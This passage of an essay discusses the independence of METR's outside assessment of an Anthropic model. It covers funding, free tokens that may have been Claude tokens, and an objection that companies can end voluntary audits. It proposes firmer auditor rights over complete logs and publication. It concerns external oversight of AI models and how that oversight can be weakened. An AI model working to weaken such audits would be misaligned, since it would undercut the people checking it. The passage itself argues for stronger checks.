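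Money is less of a concern. METR relies on donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy, and took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment. It did accept free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. If those tokens were for Claude, METR was relying partly on the model family under review, and its analysis could repeat the errors that an outside check is meant to avoid.

Gyges's objection about authority is the strongest, because a company can end a voluntary arrangement when it dislikes the findings. But METR's access has already revealed doubts that the public reports omitted, so the objection is a reason to give auditors firmer rights rather than do without auditors. The phone company's contract could give the auditor the right to draw its own sample from the complete logs, including tool results and any stored reasoning, and to publish its conclusions with a note of anything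 the company had removed.
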